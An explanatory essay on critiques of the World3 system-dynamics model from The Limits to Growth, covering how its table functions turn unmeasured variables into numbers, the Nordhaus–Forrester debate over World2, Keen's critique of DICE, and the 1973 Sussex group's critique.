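# The World3 dispute: critiques of how The Limits to Growth put numbers on unmeasured variables

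## How World3 turns unmeasured quantities into numbers

World3 is a computer simulation of the world's population, economy and natural environment from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Dennis Meadows built it between 1970 and 1972. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) bases its argument on the simulation's output. The Club of Rome is a private association that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei and others formed in 1968 because they were worried about the state of the world. The book, which sold some 10 million copies, warned that if nothing changed, the growth of population and industry would end within a century, probably in collapse.

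Critics objected at once that many of the numbers in such a model had no measurements behind them. The economist William Nordhaus raised this objection to World2, the smaller model that came before World3, and in 1973 a group at the University of Sussex raised it to World3 itself. The dispute is mostly about soft variables, which matter to the model but have no agreed unit and no measured history. Examples are the world's total pollution and the number of children that a society considers normal. World3 needs a figure for each of these variables at every simulated moment, and it produces them mechanically.

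### Stocks, flows and the equations between them

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer, had spent his early career on automatic control. In 1956 he moved to MIT's management school and began to apply the control engineer's idea of feedback to companies, where managers who reacted too late or too strongly to a change in sales produced waves of hiring and layoffs. He named the method system dynamics. A model of this kind consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate (people, factories, farmland), and flows, which fill or drain them (births and deaths, investment and depreciation). The computer moves forward in small steps of time, and at each step the arithmetic for a stock is plain bookkeeping:

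new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

A country of 100 million people with 3 million births and 1 million deaths a year has 102 million people a year later. The flows also depend on the stocks, and the path from a stock through a flow back to the same stock is a feedback loop. A loop can amplify a change, as when more people have more babies, or dampen it, as when more people leave less food per person, which raises the death rate and reduces the population.

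All of this is hard to dispute, but the third kind of equation, the auxiliary equation, is a problem. Auxiliary equations carry information from one part of the model to another, and they make up most of World3. The science writer Hayes (2012) translated the whole program, line by line, from the 1960s language DYNAMO into JavaScript. In *Computation and the Human Predicament*, he reported that only 12 of its roughly 150 equations update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest are auxiliary. Together the equations use more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

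The twelve stocks are four age groups of people; industrial capital and service capital; farmland, land that could become farmland, land under cities and factories, and soil fertility; nonrenewable resources; and persistent pollution. They fall into five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. The stocks have to balance from one year to the next, so the number of people can change only through births and deaths. Hayes pointed out that the auxiliary equations have no such constraint and can take almost any mathematical form.

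Many of the relationships in World3 are table functions. A table function is a short list of points joined by straight lines, and it fixes how one variable affects another. Several of them link hospitals to the death rate. WorldDynamics, a modern re-coding of the model, lists the equations and tables from the Meadows team's 1974 technical report, so anyone can follow the calculation by hand. The program divides the output of service capital by the population. If the result is 500 dollars a head, a table of nine values converts it into 50 dollars of health services a head. After a delay of about 20 years, another table converts the 50 dollars into a multiplier of 1.7 on life expectancy. Four more tables convert life expectancy into a death rate for each age group, and these rates then change the population.

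### From World2 to World3

World3 was developed from an earlier model, World2, and the two are easy to confuse. Hecox (1976) gives the sequence in *Limits to Growth Revisited*. Forrester addressed the Club of Rome in Bern at the end of June 1970 and had a first sketch, World1, ready in early July. The Club came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, for ten days that month to look at it, and afterwards set up a one-year research program at MIT, led by Dennis Meadows and funded with 250,000 dollars from the Volkswagen Foundation. Forrester stayed outside the project and developed World1 into World2, which he published in *World Dynamics* in 1971. World2 has five stocks: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution.

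The Meadows team built World3 by extending World2 and dividing it into more detailed sectors. The overall results stayed much the same, and according to a July 1971 newspaper report quoted by Hecox, the changes made no major difference to the forecasts of crisis. But the equations changed, so a criticism of a particular curve in World2 may not apply to World3 at all.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), the report to the Club of Rome, works through only three of World3's relationships, out of about a hundred by its own estimate. It leaves the rest to the technical report, which came out two years later.

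### The standard run

The simulated world begins in 1900 with 1.6 billion people. Its main variables roughly follow history up to 1970, as far as that history is known, and population reaches 3.5 billion. For the years after 1970, the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the system worked. They called the result the standard run.

In World3's standard run, industry grows and uses up a fixed stock of nonrenewable resources, which the team set at 250 years' supply at the 1970 rate of use. By 1970 about 5 percent of the original stock has gone. As the stock shrinks, mines get poorer, and a larger share of industrial capital has to go into obtaining resources, which leaves less for making everything else. A table function sets that share at 10 percent when half of the original stock remains, 20 percent when 40 percent remains, and 50 percent when 30 percent remains. Investment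 then falls behind depreciation and industry shrinks. Farming and health care decline too, since both depend on industry for such things as fertilizer and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays in the model, and then falls.

With 95 percent of the stock left in 1970, the world had been through only the last twentieth of the table's scale, where the share is flat at 5 percent. The steep part, which produces the collapse, covers levels of depletion that had never occurred. Mines and oil fields do tend to get costlier as they empty, so the direction is hardly in doubt, but the steepness for all resources at once is a judgment. Much of the model's behavior depends on that judgment. Thissen (1978) concluded in *Investigations into the World3 Model* that the capital and resource part of the model leads the rest and makes them follow its growth and decline.

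The team was looking for what it called behavior modes, the general shape of a path, such as smooth leveling off or overshoot and collapse. It did not claim to know dates. The team compared this to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will rise, slow down and fall, without being able to calculate how high it will go. They also said that whenever they were in doubt they had picked the most optimistic estimate, so that if anything the model let growth run on too long. On that basis they wrote that growth "will certainly stop within the next century", a stronger claim than their talk of tendencies would suggest. Hayes noticed the same mismatch and came to regard the model as more of a polemical tool than a scientific instrument.

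The standard run may underestimate the available resources. When the team doubled the estimate, growth lasted somewhat longer, and then a surge of pollution ended it instead of resource depletion. The argument that extra resources would not prevent an end to growth therefore depends on how World3 handles pollution, which the team knew far less about than mining.

### One curve, point by point

*The Limits to Growth* gives the effect of pollution on length of life as its example of a relationship that was "almost totally unknown". Statistical studies had linked pollutant concentrations to deaths only for air pollution. The team included the effect anyway because they judged that omitting it would be a worse error than guessing its size.

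It enters as a multiplier, a factor that scales a normal value up or down. If pollution shortens lives by 10 percent, the multiplier is 0.9. Here is the entire relationship, as WorldDynamics lists it:

| Pollution index (1970 = 1) | Multiplier on life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 0.55 |
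| 90 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

Between two points the program draws a straight line. If the index stands at 35, halfway between 30 and 40, the multiplier is

0.95 + (35 − 30)/(40 − 30) × (0.90 − 0.95) = 0.925

and pollution takes 7.5 percent off life expectancy.

The index is the simulated amount of persistent pollution divided by the amount in 1970, so its 1970 value is 1. That value is a tenth of the way from the first point to the second, and the multiplier there is 0.999. Global pollution up to the book's publication falls between 0 and roughly 1, so the other ten points lie beyond anything observed for the planet as a whole. People in some cities and factory towns had been exposed to far more than the average dose of a particular poison, and the team used local data where global data were missing. But that evidence covers one pollutant at a time, over a few streets or a valley.

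The team chose the points by sketching several candidate curves, all sloping downward, and trying them in the model. The model's general behavior hardly changed, so they kept the curve they found most believable, which showed almost no effect at ten times the 1970 level and a very large one at a hundred times. They wrote that if the behavior had been sensitive to the curve, they would have needed more information before including it. This procedure is reasonable if the choice of curve really does make so little difference. People kept testing whether it does for the next half century, with mixed results.

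In the standard run documented in the technical report, the index peaks at about 11. The multiplier is still 0.988 at that point, so the run never reaches the right-hand side of the curve, where the effect is large. The same index also feeds a table for the rate at which soil loses its fertility, and there the effect becomes large at much lower index values. Before any regeneration, soil loses 1 percent of its fertility a year at the 1970 level of the index and 10 percent at ten times that level. An argument about only the curve printed in the book therefore addresses the milder of the two effects.

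### Four multipliers on one life

Pollution is one of four influences on life expectancy. The others are food, health services and crowding, and World3 multiplies them:

life expectancy = normal value × food × health services × pollution × crowding

Wolfram's *Life_Expectancy*, a documentation page for another re-coding of the model, gives normal life expectancy as 28 years. The food factor is 0 with no food, 1 at a subsistence ration of 230 kilograms a year, and 1.4 at five times that. The health factor runs from 1 to 2, but before 1940 the program uses a weaker table that stops at 1.8. Hayes found that the switch leaves a visible break in the curves. The crowding factor uses two tables. One derives the urban share of the population from total population alone. The other derives a penalty for urban life from industrial output per head, and between about 270 and 860 dollars that penalty is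 negative, so crowding makes people live longer in the model.

Suppose the world has 4 billion people, with twice the subsistence ration, 40 dollars of health services and 400 dollars of industrial output per head, and pollution is at its 1970 level. The factors are then 1.2, 1.6, 0.999 and 1.04, and life expectancy is 56 years. If the pollution index rises to 50, life expectancy falls to 47.5 years. At an index of 100 the product is 11 years, but the tables that turn life expectancy into death rates cover only 20 to 80 years. That range is the clamp that Hayes mentions, and in practice it limits how large an error the multiplication can cause.

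Hayes notes that choices like multiplying the effects are buried in the model's foundations, where few readers will find them, though he doesn't call multiplying a mistake. The choice changes the results. In the model, a well-fed population with excellent health care has a life expectancy of about 78 years before pollution and crowding are counted. Pollution at 50 times the 1970 level lowers that by 15 percent, or nearly 12 years. If the team had instead added and subtracted the effects as percentages of the normal value of 28 years, the same pollution would have lowered it by about 4 years.

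Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the four factors is 10 percent too high, the product is 46 percent too high (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.46). If each is 10 percent too low, the product is 34 percent too low. In the example, 56 years becomes 82 or 37. The next table widens the range further. It gives a death rate for children under 15 of about 1.1 percent a year at 56 years, 2.8 percent at 37 years, and 0.1 percent at the top of the scale. Errors of 10 percent in the inputs can therefore produce a 28-fold range in the child death rate.

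This is the bad case, since four unrelated errors would partly cancel and the typical error would be more like 20 percent. The team also compared the model's output with history from 1900 to 1970, and a life expectancy that was off by a third would have made the population wildly wrong. But this comparison constrains the product of the factors much more than each individual factor. A food effect that is too strong and a health effect that is too weak can together reproduce the past well, then give wrong results once food and health services stop moving in step, as they do in a collapse.

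### The firm variables and the soft ones

Some of World3's quantities rest on good records, and a fair list would include them alongside the doubtful ones.

| Quantity | Form it takes in World3 | What stood behind it around 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Population, births, deaths | People, in four age groups | Censuses and registers, good in some countries and patchy in others |
| Farmland | Hectares | Land surveys |
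| Industrial output | Dollars | National accounts |
| Nonrenewable resources | Generic "resource units" | Reserve estimates for separate minerals, which the team added together |
| Family-size norm | Multiplier that falls from 1.25 to 0.75 as output per head rises | Birth rates by country, and surveys of how many children people wanted |
| Crowding | Multiplier that two tables produce between them | No direct measurement of the combined effect |
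| Persistent pollution | Ratio to the 1970 level | No measured series for the total |

The family-size norm is only partly supported by evidence. *The Limits to Growth* shows that birth rates fall fairly regularly as national income rises, across countries with very different religions and politics, though it notes that income need not be the direct cause. It also cites survey answers about wanting more than four children and an economist's account of how parents weigh the value of a child against its cost. There is therefore real evidence that the norm falls as income rises, and that it does so after a long delay. There is much less evidence for the companion table on how families respond to the norm. In that table, families want half as many children when output per head is a fifth below its recent average as they do when it is a fifth above.

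Hayes compares World3 with climate models, which have a firmer basis. Their structure is similar, with flows, accumulations and feedback over several decades. But climate models deal mainly with physics and chemistry that scientists understand well, draw on decades of careful measurements, and have several hundred people working on them. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, with no statistical analysis of the errors in its inputs. Hayes allows that social systems have no natural laws of the same predictive power, so the comparison is a little unfair to anyone who wants to model them.

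### Five things that "arbitrary" can mean

People who call World3 arbitrary may be making any of five separate complaints, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

The simplest complaint is that a value has no support, such as the 250 years of resources or the normal lifetime of 28 years. This is also the easiest complaint to address, because someone can look for a better figure or run the model with a range of figures and see whether the outcome changes.

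A curve's shape can also lack support outside the observed range, as in the tables for pollution and for the cost of obtaining resources. Better data about the present help little here, because present conditions are at the very end of the scale. Modelers can only try other shapes, as the team did, or argue from physics and from local disasters.

The problem is more serious when a variable has no clear referent. For example, it is unclear what an inspector would have to measure to report that world pollution stood at 40. The Club of Rome report lists the kinds of pollutants it means (lead, mercury, asbestos, stable pesticides, radioactive isotopes), but World3 never adds up measured quantities of any of them. It calculates industrial pollution as resource use times three constants, then adds farming's share. The pollution index therefore largely repeats the resource-use figure, after a delay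 and some decay. Testing different values helps less than it would with an ordinary constant, because nobody can say what range is reasonable.

Critics often confuse this with lumping different things into one variable, which is a separate fault. Each resource in the stock is well defined, and geologists estimate it in tons or barrels. Hayes lists coal, oil, iron, aluminum, diamonds and building stone, which World3 treats as one substance. A single stock implies that plenty of one resource makes up for a shortage of another, and that all of them become scarce together. The team knew that each resource would run down at its own level and rate, but defended the lumping as necessary to keep the model understandable. The natural remedy is to split the variable and check whether the result still holds. A later Club of Rome model, by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, did this for geography by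 dividing the world into regions.

The remaining criticism is of the rule for combining effects, and it would apply even if every table in the model were correct. Researchers could measure precisely how hunger and pollution each affect life expectancy and still not know whether to multiply the two effects, add them, or use only the worse one. To find out, they would need mortality data from populations that had suffered both at once, in varying proportions.

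## Economists against World2, 1971 to 1974

The economists who attacked the world models in the early 1970s mostly targeted World2, although World3 got more publicity. Potomac Associates, the research organization behind *The Limits to Growth*, hired a public relations firm to promote the book, and 250 guests attended its launch in Washington in March 1972. Forrester's *World Dynamics*, published the year before, got little notice outside the scientific journals, but it described World2 in full, so critics could work through the equations. Most critics of World3 had to wait for the 1974 technical report, though Hecox recounts that a few groups got drafts.

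Forrester had also more or less invited the attack. He wrote in *World Dynamics* that he trusted World2 more than any other model available to him and would therefore use it to recommend action. He added that anyone who believed in a different model should publish it in the same detail so that people could compare the two.

In April 1972 Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross reviewed *World Dynamics* and *The Limits to Growth* together in the *New York Times Book Review*. Ross later said in Willem Oltmans's book of interviews, *On Growth* (1974), that the work fell far short of decent standards of scholarly inquiry. The attack that people still cite is *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), by Nordhaus of Yale. It goes through World2 sector by sector, and copies circulated privately in Europe and North America before the *Economic Journal* published it in December 1973.

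Nordhaus counted 43 variables in World2, joined by 22 nonlinear relationships and several linear ones. "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies," he wrote. He told Oltmans in an interview that the model might as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars until somebody tested it.

Taken literally, the charge is too strong, because Forrester ran World2 from 1900 to 1970 to make sure that it roughly followed history. Ugo Bardi, in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), defends Forrester by pointing out that Newton, too, guessed the form of his law of gravitation and then checked it against the planets, rather than fitting curves to data. But Newton had one constant to adjust, while Forrester had 22 curves and a handful of smooth historical series to check them against. Errors in one curve can then hide errors in another,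 as with World3's factors for life expectancy.

### The birth rate and what moves with it

Nordhaus's main case was the population sector of World2, in which, he said, population grows faster as people get richer. He likened this to Malthus's iron law, under which every gain in income leads to population growth until everyone is back on the edge of starvation. Almost every empirical study had found the opposite, that population growth slows with affluence. Nordhaus plotted birth rates against national product for several countries and put World2's assumption on the same graph, where it looked completely wrong. If the assumption was wrong, the error mattered a great deal, because he found that in a simplified version of World2 a constant or slowly shrinking population became richer than any in history.

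Forrester, Low and Mass replied to Nordhaus in "The Debate on World Dynamics" (1974), published in *Policy Sciences*, a journal few economists read. Bardi writes that the *Economic Journal* refused to print the reply, but in the book chapter he reprints below that claim, he admits he has no record that Forrester asked it to.

Their main objection was that Nordhaus had compared a partial relation with a total one. His curve for World2 showed how population responds when non-food consumption per head rises while food per head, crowding and pollution stay fixed. Nordhaus himself had written that he was holding these other factors constant. The real-world figures showed what happened when everything changed at once.

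A small invented model shows how much the two can differ. In this model, births per 1,000 people equal 30 times an income multiplier times a crowding multiplier. Higher income raises births, which is the kind of assumption Nordhaus objected to. Richer societies are also more crowded, and crowding reduces births.

| Income | Income multiplier | Crowding multiplier | Births per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
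| Low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30.0 |
| Middle | 1.1 | 0.8 | 26.4 |
| High | 1.2 | 0.6 | 21.6 |

Births fall by more than a quarter between the poor society and the rich one, although income alone raises them. A critic who held crowding at its lowest value would get 30, 33 and 36 from the model, compare them with the observed 30, 26.4 and 21.6, and conclude that the model had the direction wrong. But the model produces the observed figures exactly when crowding varies too.

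So Forrester and his colleagues were right that the mismatch in Nordhaus's graph doesn't refute the curve in World2. But they also claimed that Nordhaus's data supported their assumptions, and they ran the whole model to show that its birth rates changed with income much as the historical ones had. According to Bardi, Myrtveit (2005) reexamined the question in *The World Model Controversy* and agreed with them.

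This is weak support, as a second version of the same small model shows. In this version, more income lowers births instead of raising them, with multipliers of 1.0, 0.88 and 0.8. Crowding has almost no effect, with multipliers of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Births are again 30, 26.4 and 21.6. If income and crowding always rise together in the data, both versions fit equally well.

The two models give different birth rates when income and crowding stop moving together. Suppose a collapse returns income to its low level while the world is still as crowded as before. The birth rate is then 18 per 1,000 (30 × 1.0 × 0.6) if income raises births, and 27 (30 × 1.0 × 0.9) if income lowers them. Collapse was the very situation people consulted World2 about. To choose between the models, somebody would have had to compare societies with similar crowding and different incomes. A plot of births against income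 doesn't make that comparison, and neither does a run of the full model that happens to resemble the plot.

Births and population growth are also easy to confuse here. Forrester and colleagues described the disputed curve as the net birth rate, meaning births minus deaths, whereas Bardi describes Nordhaus's graph as one of birth rates. The birth rate can fall while the net rate rises. If a rise in income takes births from 40 to 34 per 1,000 and deaths from 28 to 20, the population grows by 1.4 percent a year instead of 1.2, even though families have fewer children. A model in which growth speeds up with income, at least for a while, is therefore less absurd than Nordhaus made it sound. Forrester also told Oltmans that Nordhaus had made cruder mistakes, confusing a function with its derivative and reading a variable in the wrong units.

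Nordhaus tentatively said that World3 shared the population flaw. But the criticism doesn't apply to World3, at least for births, because its family-size norm falls as output per head rises.

Forrester's defenders can apply the point about partial relations where it doesn't hold. Nordhaus wrote that in World2, twice as many blast furnaces and twice as many ore fields would give four times as much pig iron. Bardi replies that Nordhaus was again looking at one equation in isolation, and that the other equations will correct it. But Nordhaus's objection is about how much output comes from given amounts of capital and ore, and that depends on the one equation. If it multiplies the two, doubling both quadruples output. Feedback from the rest of the model affects how much capital and ore there will be next year, but the same equation then applies to those amounts, and Bardi doesn't show otherwise.

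### Prices, substitutes and inventions

Nordhaus also complained that World2 has no prices. In the model, he told Oltmans, resources run down and nobody economizes, recycles or even gets upset; people follow one another over the cliff like lemmings. In a real economy, a scarce material gets more expensive and its users look for a more plentiful one. He limited this argument to things that someone can own, such as coal, ores and oil. Prices don't protect clean air and water, so for those he put some hope in politics, which World2 also leaves out.

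Forrester answered that prices allocate the remaining supply but can't put more ore in the ground. Rising prices do make poorer deposits worth working, but this takes more capital and labor for the same output, and he said both World2 and World3 already included that effect in physical terms. He also quoted Henry Wallich, another Yale economist, who doubted that markets would anticipate a distant shortage in time. Forrester even expected explicit prices and finance to make the simulated world less stable.

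This deals with rising costs but not with substitution, though the doubt about foresight is fair. World2 has a single stock of natural resources, enough for 400 years at the rate of use at the time, so the model has no substitute when that stock runs low. Nordhaus expected petroleum to run out long before 400 years if use continued at the same rate, but he considered the supply of some inputs for fusion and plastics practically infinite. The single stock in both World2 and World3 hides this difference.

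They had a similar argument about technical progress. Nordhaus cited studies by John Kendrick and Edward Denison of growth in what an economy produces from the same labor, capital, land and resources. This gain had been 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century, which compounds to about 4 to 19 times the output from the same inputs. He said World2 included no such gain and no inventions.

That surprised Forrester, who had stated in *World Dynamics* that capital includes education and the results of research, because knowledge builds on itself and wears out much as machinery does. Most know-how is in people's heads, he told Oltmans, and each generation has to pay to rebuild it. So Nordhaus was wrong to say that World2 had no place for technology. But Forrester also wrote that this combined stock of capital and knowledge could raise the standard of living, make capital accumulation more efficient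 and increase farm yields. He did not list making the same product with less ore or less pollution.

A modeler who leaves out resource-saving inventions in effect sets their contribution to zero, which can decide the outcome. If use grows by 3 percent a year, the 400-year stock runs out in about 87 years. If inventions cut that growth to 1.5 percent, the stock lasts about 130 years, and if they cancel the growth altogether, it lasts the full 400. Kendrick and Denison's figures don't show which case is realistic, because they cover all inputs together and not resources alone.

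Solow (1973), in *Is the End of the World at Hand?*, made the general objection that the typical result of the "Doomsday Models" is "more nearly an assumption than a conclusion", because so little reasoning separates the two. The models assume that a stock is finite, that people use a growing amount of it each year, and that nothing slows this growth until the stock is nearly gone. Collapse follows by arithmetic, and the computer mainly adds dates. Solow referred to the models in the plural, and his objection applies to World3 as well as World2. Spodek reprinted the passage decades later in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read the book*.

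A short argument can still be sound. The economists in this dispute didn't need to deny that the planet is finite. They disagreed with Forrester over whether something would slow the use of resources early enough, and World2 can't help answer that question because an answer is built into its structure.

Carl Kaysen of the Institute for Advanced Study felt that the causes of growth lay deeper in the social order than either model showed. When Oltmans raised this with Forrester, Forrester said he had deliberately left out prices and psychological reactions to keep the model simple, and had represented them through the tangible variables that cause them. As a result, people in World2 can't learn to react differently to the same levels of capital, food, crowding, pollution and resources.

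### A forecast of 130 years

Nordhaus also objected to the length of the forecast. He wrote that long-run economic forecasts had mostly gone badly, and that Forrester showed a lack of humility in predicting 130 years ahead and putting the peak of the world's material standard of living in 1990. Forrester had warned that he was sketching only broad features of the world and that he made no allowance for changes in people's values once they saw the danger, but he also wanted to recommend action based on this sketch. The date has not held up, since world output per person is far higher today than it was in 1990. The general pattern of growth followed by decline is harder to test, because a decline could always come later.

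Nordhaus preferred much smaller models. He and James Tobin, also at Yale, had studied population, resources and consumption with models of one or two equations fitted to American data. Nordhaus said that with dozens of nonlinear relations, "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built." Small models do make it easier to find the assumption that drives a result. But Forrester was asking what happens when the whole world runs short of something it can't replace. That has never happened, so Nordhaus had no measurements of it in his American data either.

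After the Meadows team published a sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, Nordhaus (1992) wrote that the team had not estimated World3's equations statistically but seemed to have calibrated some of them, such as the one for population, to available data. This is consistent with his 1973 charge of "measurement without data", which he made against World2, though Bardi reads it as backtracking.

### The same charge against Nordhaus

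Nordhaus later built DICE, the best-known model that combines the economy with the climate, and in 2018 he received the Nobel memorial prize in economics for his climate work. Such models need a damage function, a formula that turns degrees of warming into lost output. In 2020 Steve Keen, an economist at University College London, argued in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* that the numbers behind these functions have the same fault that Nordhaus had found in Forrester's work. Willer (2023) submitted Keen's paper to the Oregon legislature in support of a fossil fuel divestment bill.

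Keen goes back to a 1991 table in which Nordhaus sorted American output by its exposure to climate. Nordhaus put 3 percent in highly sensitive sectors, 10 percent in moderately sensitive ones and about 87 percent in sectors that warming would hardly affect. His examples of safe activities were heart surgery and making microprocessors in clean rooms, but the 87 percent also includes mining, transport, trade and nearly everything else that isn't farming or forestry. According to Keen, later studies of this type assumed much the same, and so did the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), except that it counted mining as exposed.

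Keen's other main criticism resembles the old dispute over birth rates. Some economists measured how income varies with temperature from place to place today, then used that relation to predict the effect of warming over time. Keen repeats the exercise with American states. Output per head falls by 0.318 percent of the national average times the square of the difference in temperature, so a state 4 degrees warmer than the average is about 5 percent poorer (0.318 × 16 = 5.1). But Florida is a warm state in a country, and on a planet, with cooler regions, so the comparison can't show what would happen to Florida or anywhere else if the whole planet warmed by 4 degrees. In 1973 Nordhaus had used data in which everything varies to judge a curve that holds everything else fixed. The economists Keen criticizes applied a relation measured in a roughly stable climate to a world in which the climate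 changes everywhere.

Others have criticized DICE too. *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model* (Fiddaman, 1995) found, from a system dynamics perspective, that key variables come from outside the model. *DICE* (Ursin, 2024) cites leading economists who consider the model fundamentally unreliable.

Part of Keen's charge is unfair. The 1991 table starts from national income figures, and the regional studies use measured temperatures and incomes. The economists had data but drew conclusions that the data can't support. That may do as much harm as drawing a curve without observations, but it calls for a different remedy. Keen also writes that Nordhaus made up numbers to support a belief he already held, but a poor method doesn't prove he had that motive. The IPCC was fairly open about the weaknesses. It put the loss from about 2 degrees of further warming at 0.2 to 2 percent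 of income, and warned in the same passage that many assumptions were disputable and many estimates left out catastrophic changes and tipping points.

Even if all of Keen's criticisms of Nordhaus's later work are correct, they don't support World2, because Forrester's curves need their own evidence.

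## The Sussex group on World3's data and table functions, 1973

The first detailed critique of World3's own equations came from the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU), which studies how research and technology develop and how governments can influence them. Thirteen researchers wrote the fourteen-chapter book, published in Britain as *Thinking about the Future* and in the United States as *Models of Doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973). The American edition added a 24-page reply by the modelers, "A Response to Sussex". The book's editors were Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist; Christopher Freeman, an economist; Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist; and Keith Pavitt, who worked on technology policy. Jahoda chaired the project and, according to the University of Sussex's *Marie Jahoda Annual Lecture*, provided its overall guidance.

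MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, recounts that SPRU invited Donella and Dennis Meadows to Sussex in July 1972, a few months after *The Limits to Growth* came out, and that the couple helped their critics by giving them the unpublished technical reports. Dennis Meadows left thinking that his hosts broadly agreed with him, but they were convinced that MIT would prefer frank criticism to flattery. They published their book within a year. Most of its readers could not check either side's account of the equations until the technical report appeared in 1974.

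The Sussex group wrote that population and industry can't grow exponentially forever on a finite planet, and Freeman called the world models "one of the most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science". Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow found the database inaccurate but said this was not the Meadows team's fault, and they hoped the work would lead people to collect better statistics. Cole complained that World3 had about three times as many equations as World2 but no better data behind them. In his best-known remark, which was about World2, he said the only real data in the model seemed to be the world's population in 1900 and 1970.

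### Sector by sector

William Page wrote the chapter on nonrenewable resources. The team's evidence here was its reserve estimates for separate minerals. Growing use empties such reserves early, as it does World2's 400-year stock. In the chromium example in *The Limits to Growth*, known reserves last 95 years instead of 420 if use grows by 2.6 percent a year, and five times the reserves last only 154 years. The formula is

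years left = ln(1 + growth rate × years left at constant use) ÷ growth rate

and the logarithm is why a much larger stock buys so little time. A critic who only argued for a larger initial stock would therefore gain little. According to Hecox, Page's chapter describes how the models might work with more optimistic assumptions about technology as well as resources. This is the stronger line of attack, because reserves are only what companies have found and can mine at a profit. If exploration and better mining keep adding to them, the outcome depends on how fast they do so, which no reserve estimate can show. The modelers answered that they had already allowed for technical progress. In the 2004 edition of their book they listed resource discovery and substitution among the technologies built into World3 from the start.

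Page also covered population, in one chapter on World3's population sector and another on forecasting. In the second he reviewed earlier long-range population forecasts, found that they had all gone wrong, and expected MIT's figures to turn out too low. *The Limits to Growth* had projected 7 billion people for about the turn of the century. MacNeil compares this with the actual 6.27 billion in 2002, which makes the projection about 12 percent too high. Page was therefore right to expect an error but wrong about its direction. The 7 billion comes from the book's opening chapter on exponential growth, before it introduces World3, so the error is evidence against a simple projection more than against World3's birth tables. Page accepted the modelers' main defense on this point, writing that they were showing where present trends would lead if nothing changed drastically and were not trying to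 predict the future.

In agriculture, World3 starts with about 3.2 billion hectares of farmable land and uses a table to convert fertilizer and other inputs into higher yields. Land surveys and farm statistics give some support to both the land figure and the table. The Sussex group objected that farming methods keep improving, and that with continued technical change any physical limit to farm output would lie beyond the period the model covers. The modelers replied that World3 already included ordinary agricultural improvement, and that users could switch on unconventional yield gains and erosion control at a chosen date.

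Cole and Curnow were harsher about the links between industry, pollution and farming. They wrote that without firm evidence, "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary". One such link is World3's table for the effect of air pollution on crops. Yields stay the same until world industry reaches ten times its 1970 output, and at twenty times they are 30 percent lower. MacNeil calls the word "arbitrary" a rhetorical exaggeration, since the Sussex group agreed that such effects exist. But the word is fair as a comment on the size of the effect, because world industry had never reached ten times its 1970 output.

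The figures for industrial capital look better supported, since national accounts gave the team something to work from. In World3's standard run, three dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year, once the share that goes into obtaining resources is subtracted, and capital lasts 14 years on average. These values stay fixed from 1900 to 2100. Freeman argued that MIT underestimated continuous technical progress, and he briefly mentions the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

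output = A × capital^a × labor^(1 − a)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually assume rises every year. Nordhaus said World2 lacked this gain. In 2004 the modelers complained that the assumption treats technology as automatic, immediate and free. Even with such a gain, World3 might still collapse, because people in the model use more resources as industrial output per head rises.

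World3 has no separate energy sector and puts fuels and metals in the same stock. The Sussex group objected that new energy sources would replace the old ones. They thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion within 30 years, and if that took longer, there would still be the Alberta oil sands, Venezuelan heavy oil, oil shale and fuels made from coal. No fusion plant supplies a power grid today. Alberta's oil sands did become a major source of oil, so the group was partly right about supply, though MacNeil stresses how much environmental damage the extraction has done. The oil sands are a good example of what the modelers meant in "A Response to Sussex" when they objected to treating technology as cost-free and purely beneficial.

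### Differences between countries used as history

According to the essayist eoinaldo, in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the Sussex critique objected that World3 inferred time series, which follow one country through the years, from cross-sections, which compare many countries at one date. World3's family-size norm, for example, relies partly on a comparison of birth rates in rich and poor countries, and the whole world moves along the norm's curve as it gets richer. In the tables that WorldDynamics lists, the norm is five children at zero industrial output per head, four at 200 dollars, 3.6 at 400 and three at 800. If output per head falls, the norm goes back up the same curve after a delay.

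But a cross-section can't show how a country got to its position on the curve, or whether it would go back the same way. Suppose that countries with an income of 200 dollars a head have 40 births per 1,000 people, and countries with 1,000 dollars have 30. A poor country then grows until it reaches 1,000 dollars, and later a collapse takes it back to 200. The result depends on what produced the original difference:

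| Cause of the difference between countries | Births per 1,000 after growth to $1,000 | Births per 1,000 after the fall back to $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Income itself | 30 | 40 |
| Old customs that income doesn't change | 40 | 40 |
| Schooling and contraception, which spread with growth and then stay | 30 | 30 |

The cross-section is the same in all three cases, and World3's curve assumes the first. Even a time series from a growing country would rule out only the second, because income and schooling have the same effect until income falls. To tell the first from the third, researchers would also need to follow countries through long declines, and they had few such declines to study.

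There was already some evidence that birth rates could fall for reasons other than income. Hecox cites the economist Mahbub ul Haq, who reported in 1972 that fertility had started to fall in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. Some critics also thought vigorous family-planning programs could lower birth rates while incomes were still low. World3 barely allows for this, because it ties fertility largely to economic conditions.

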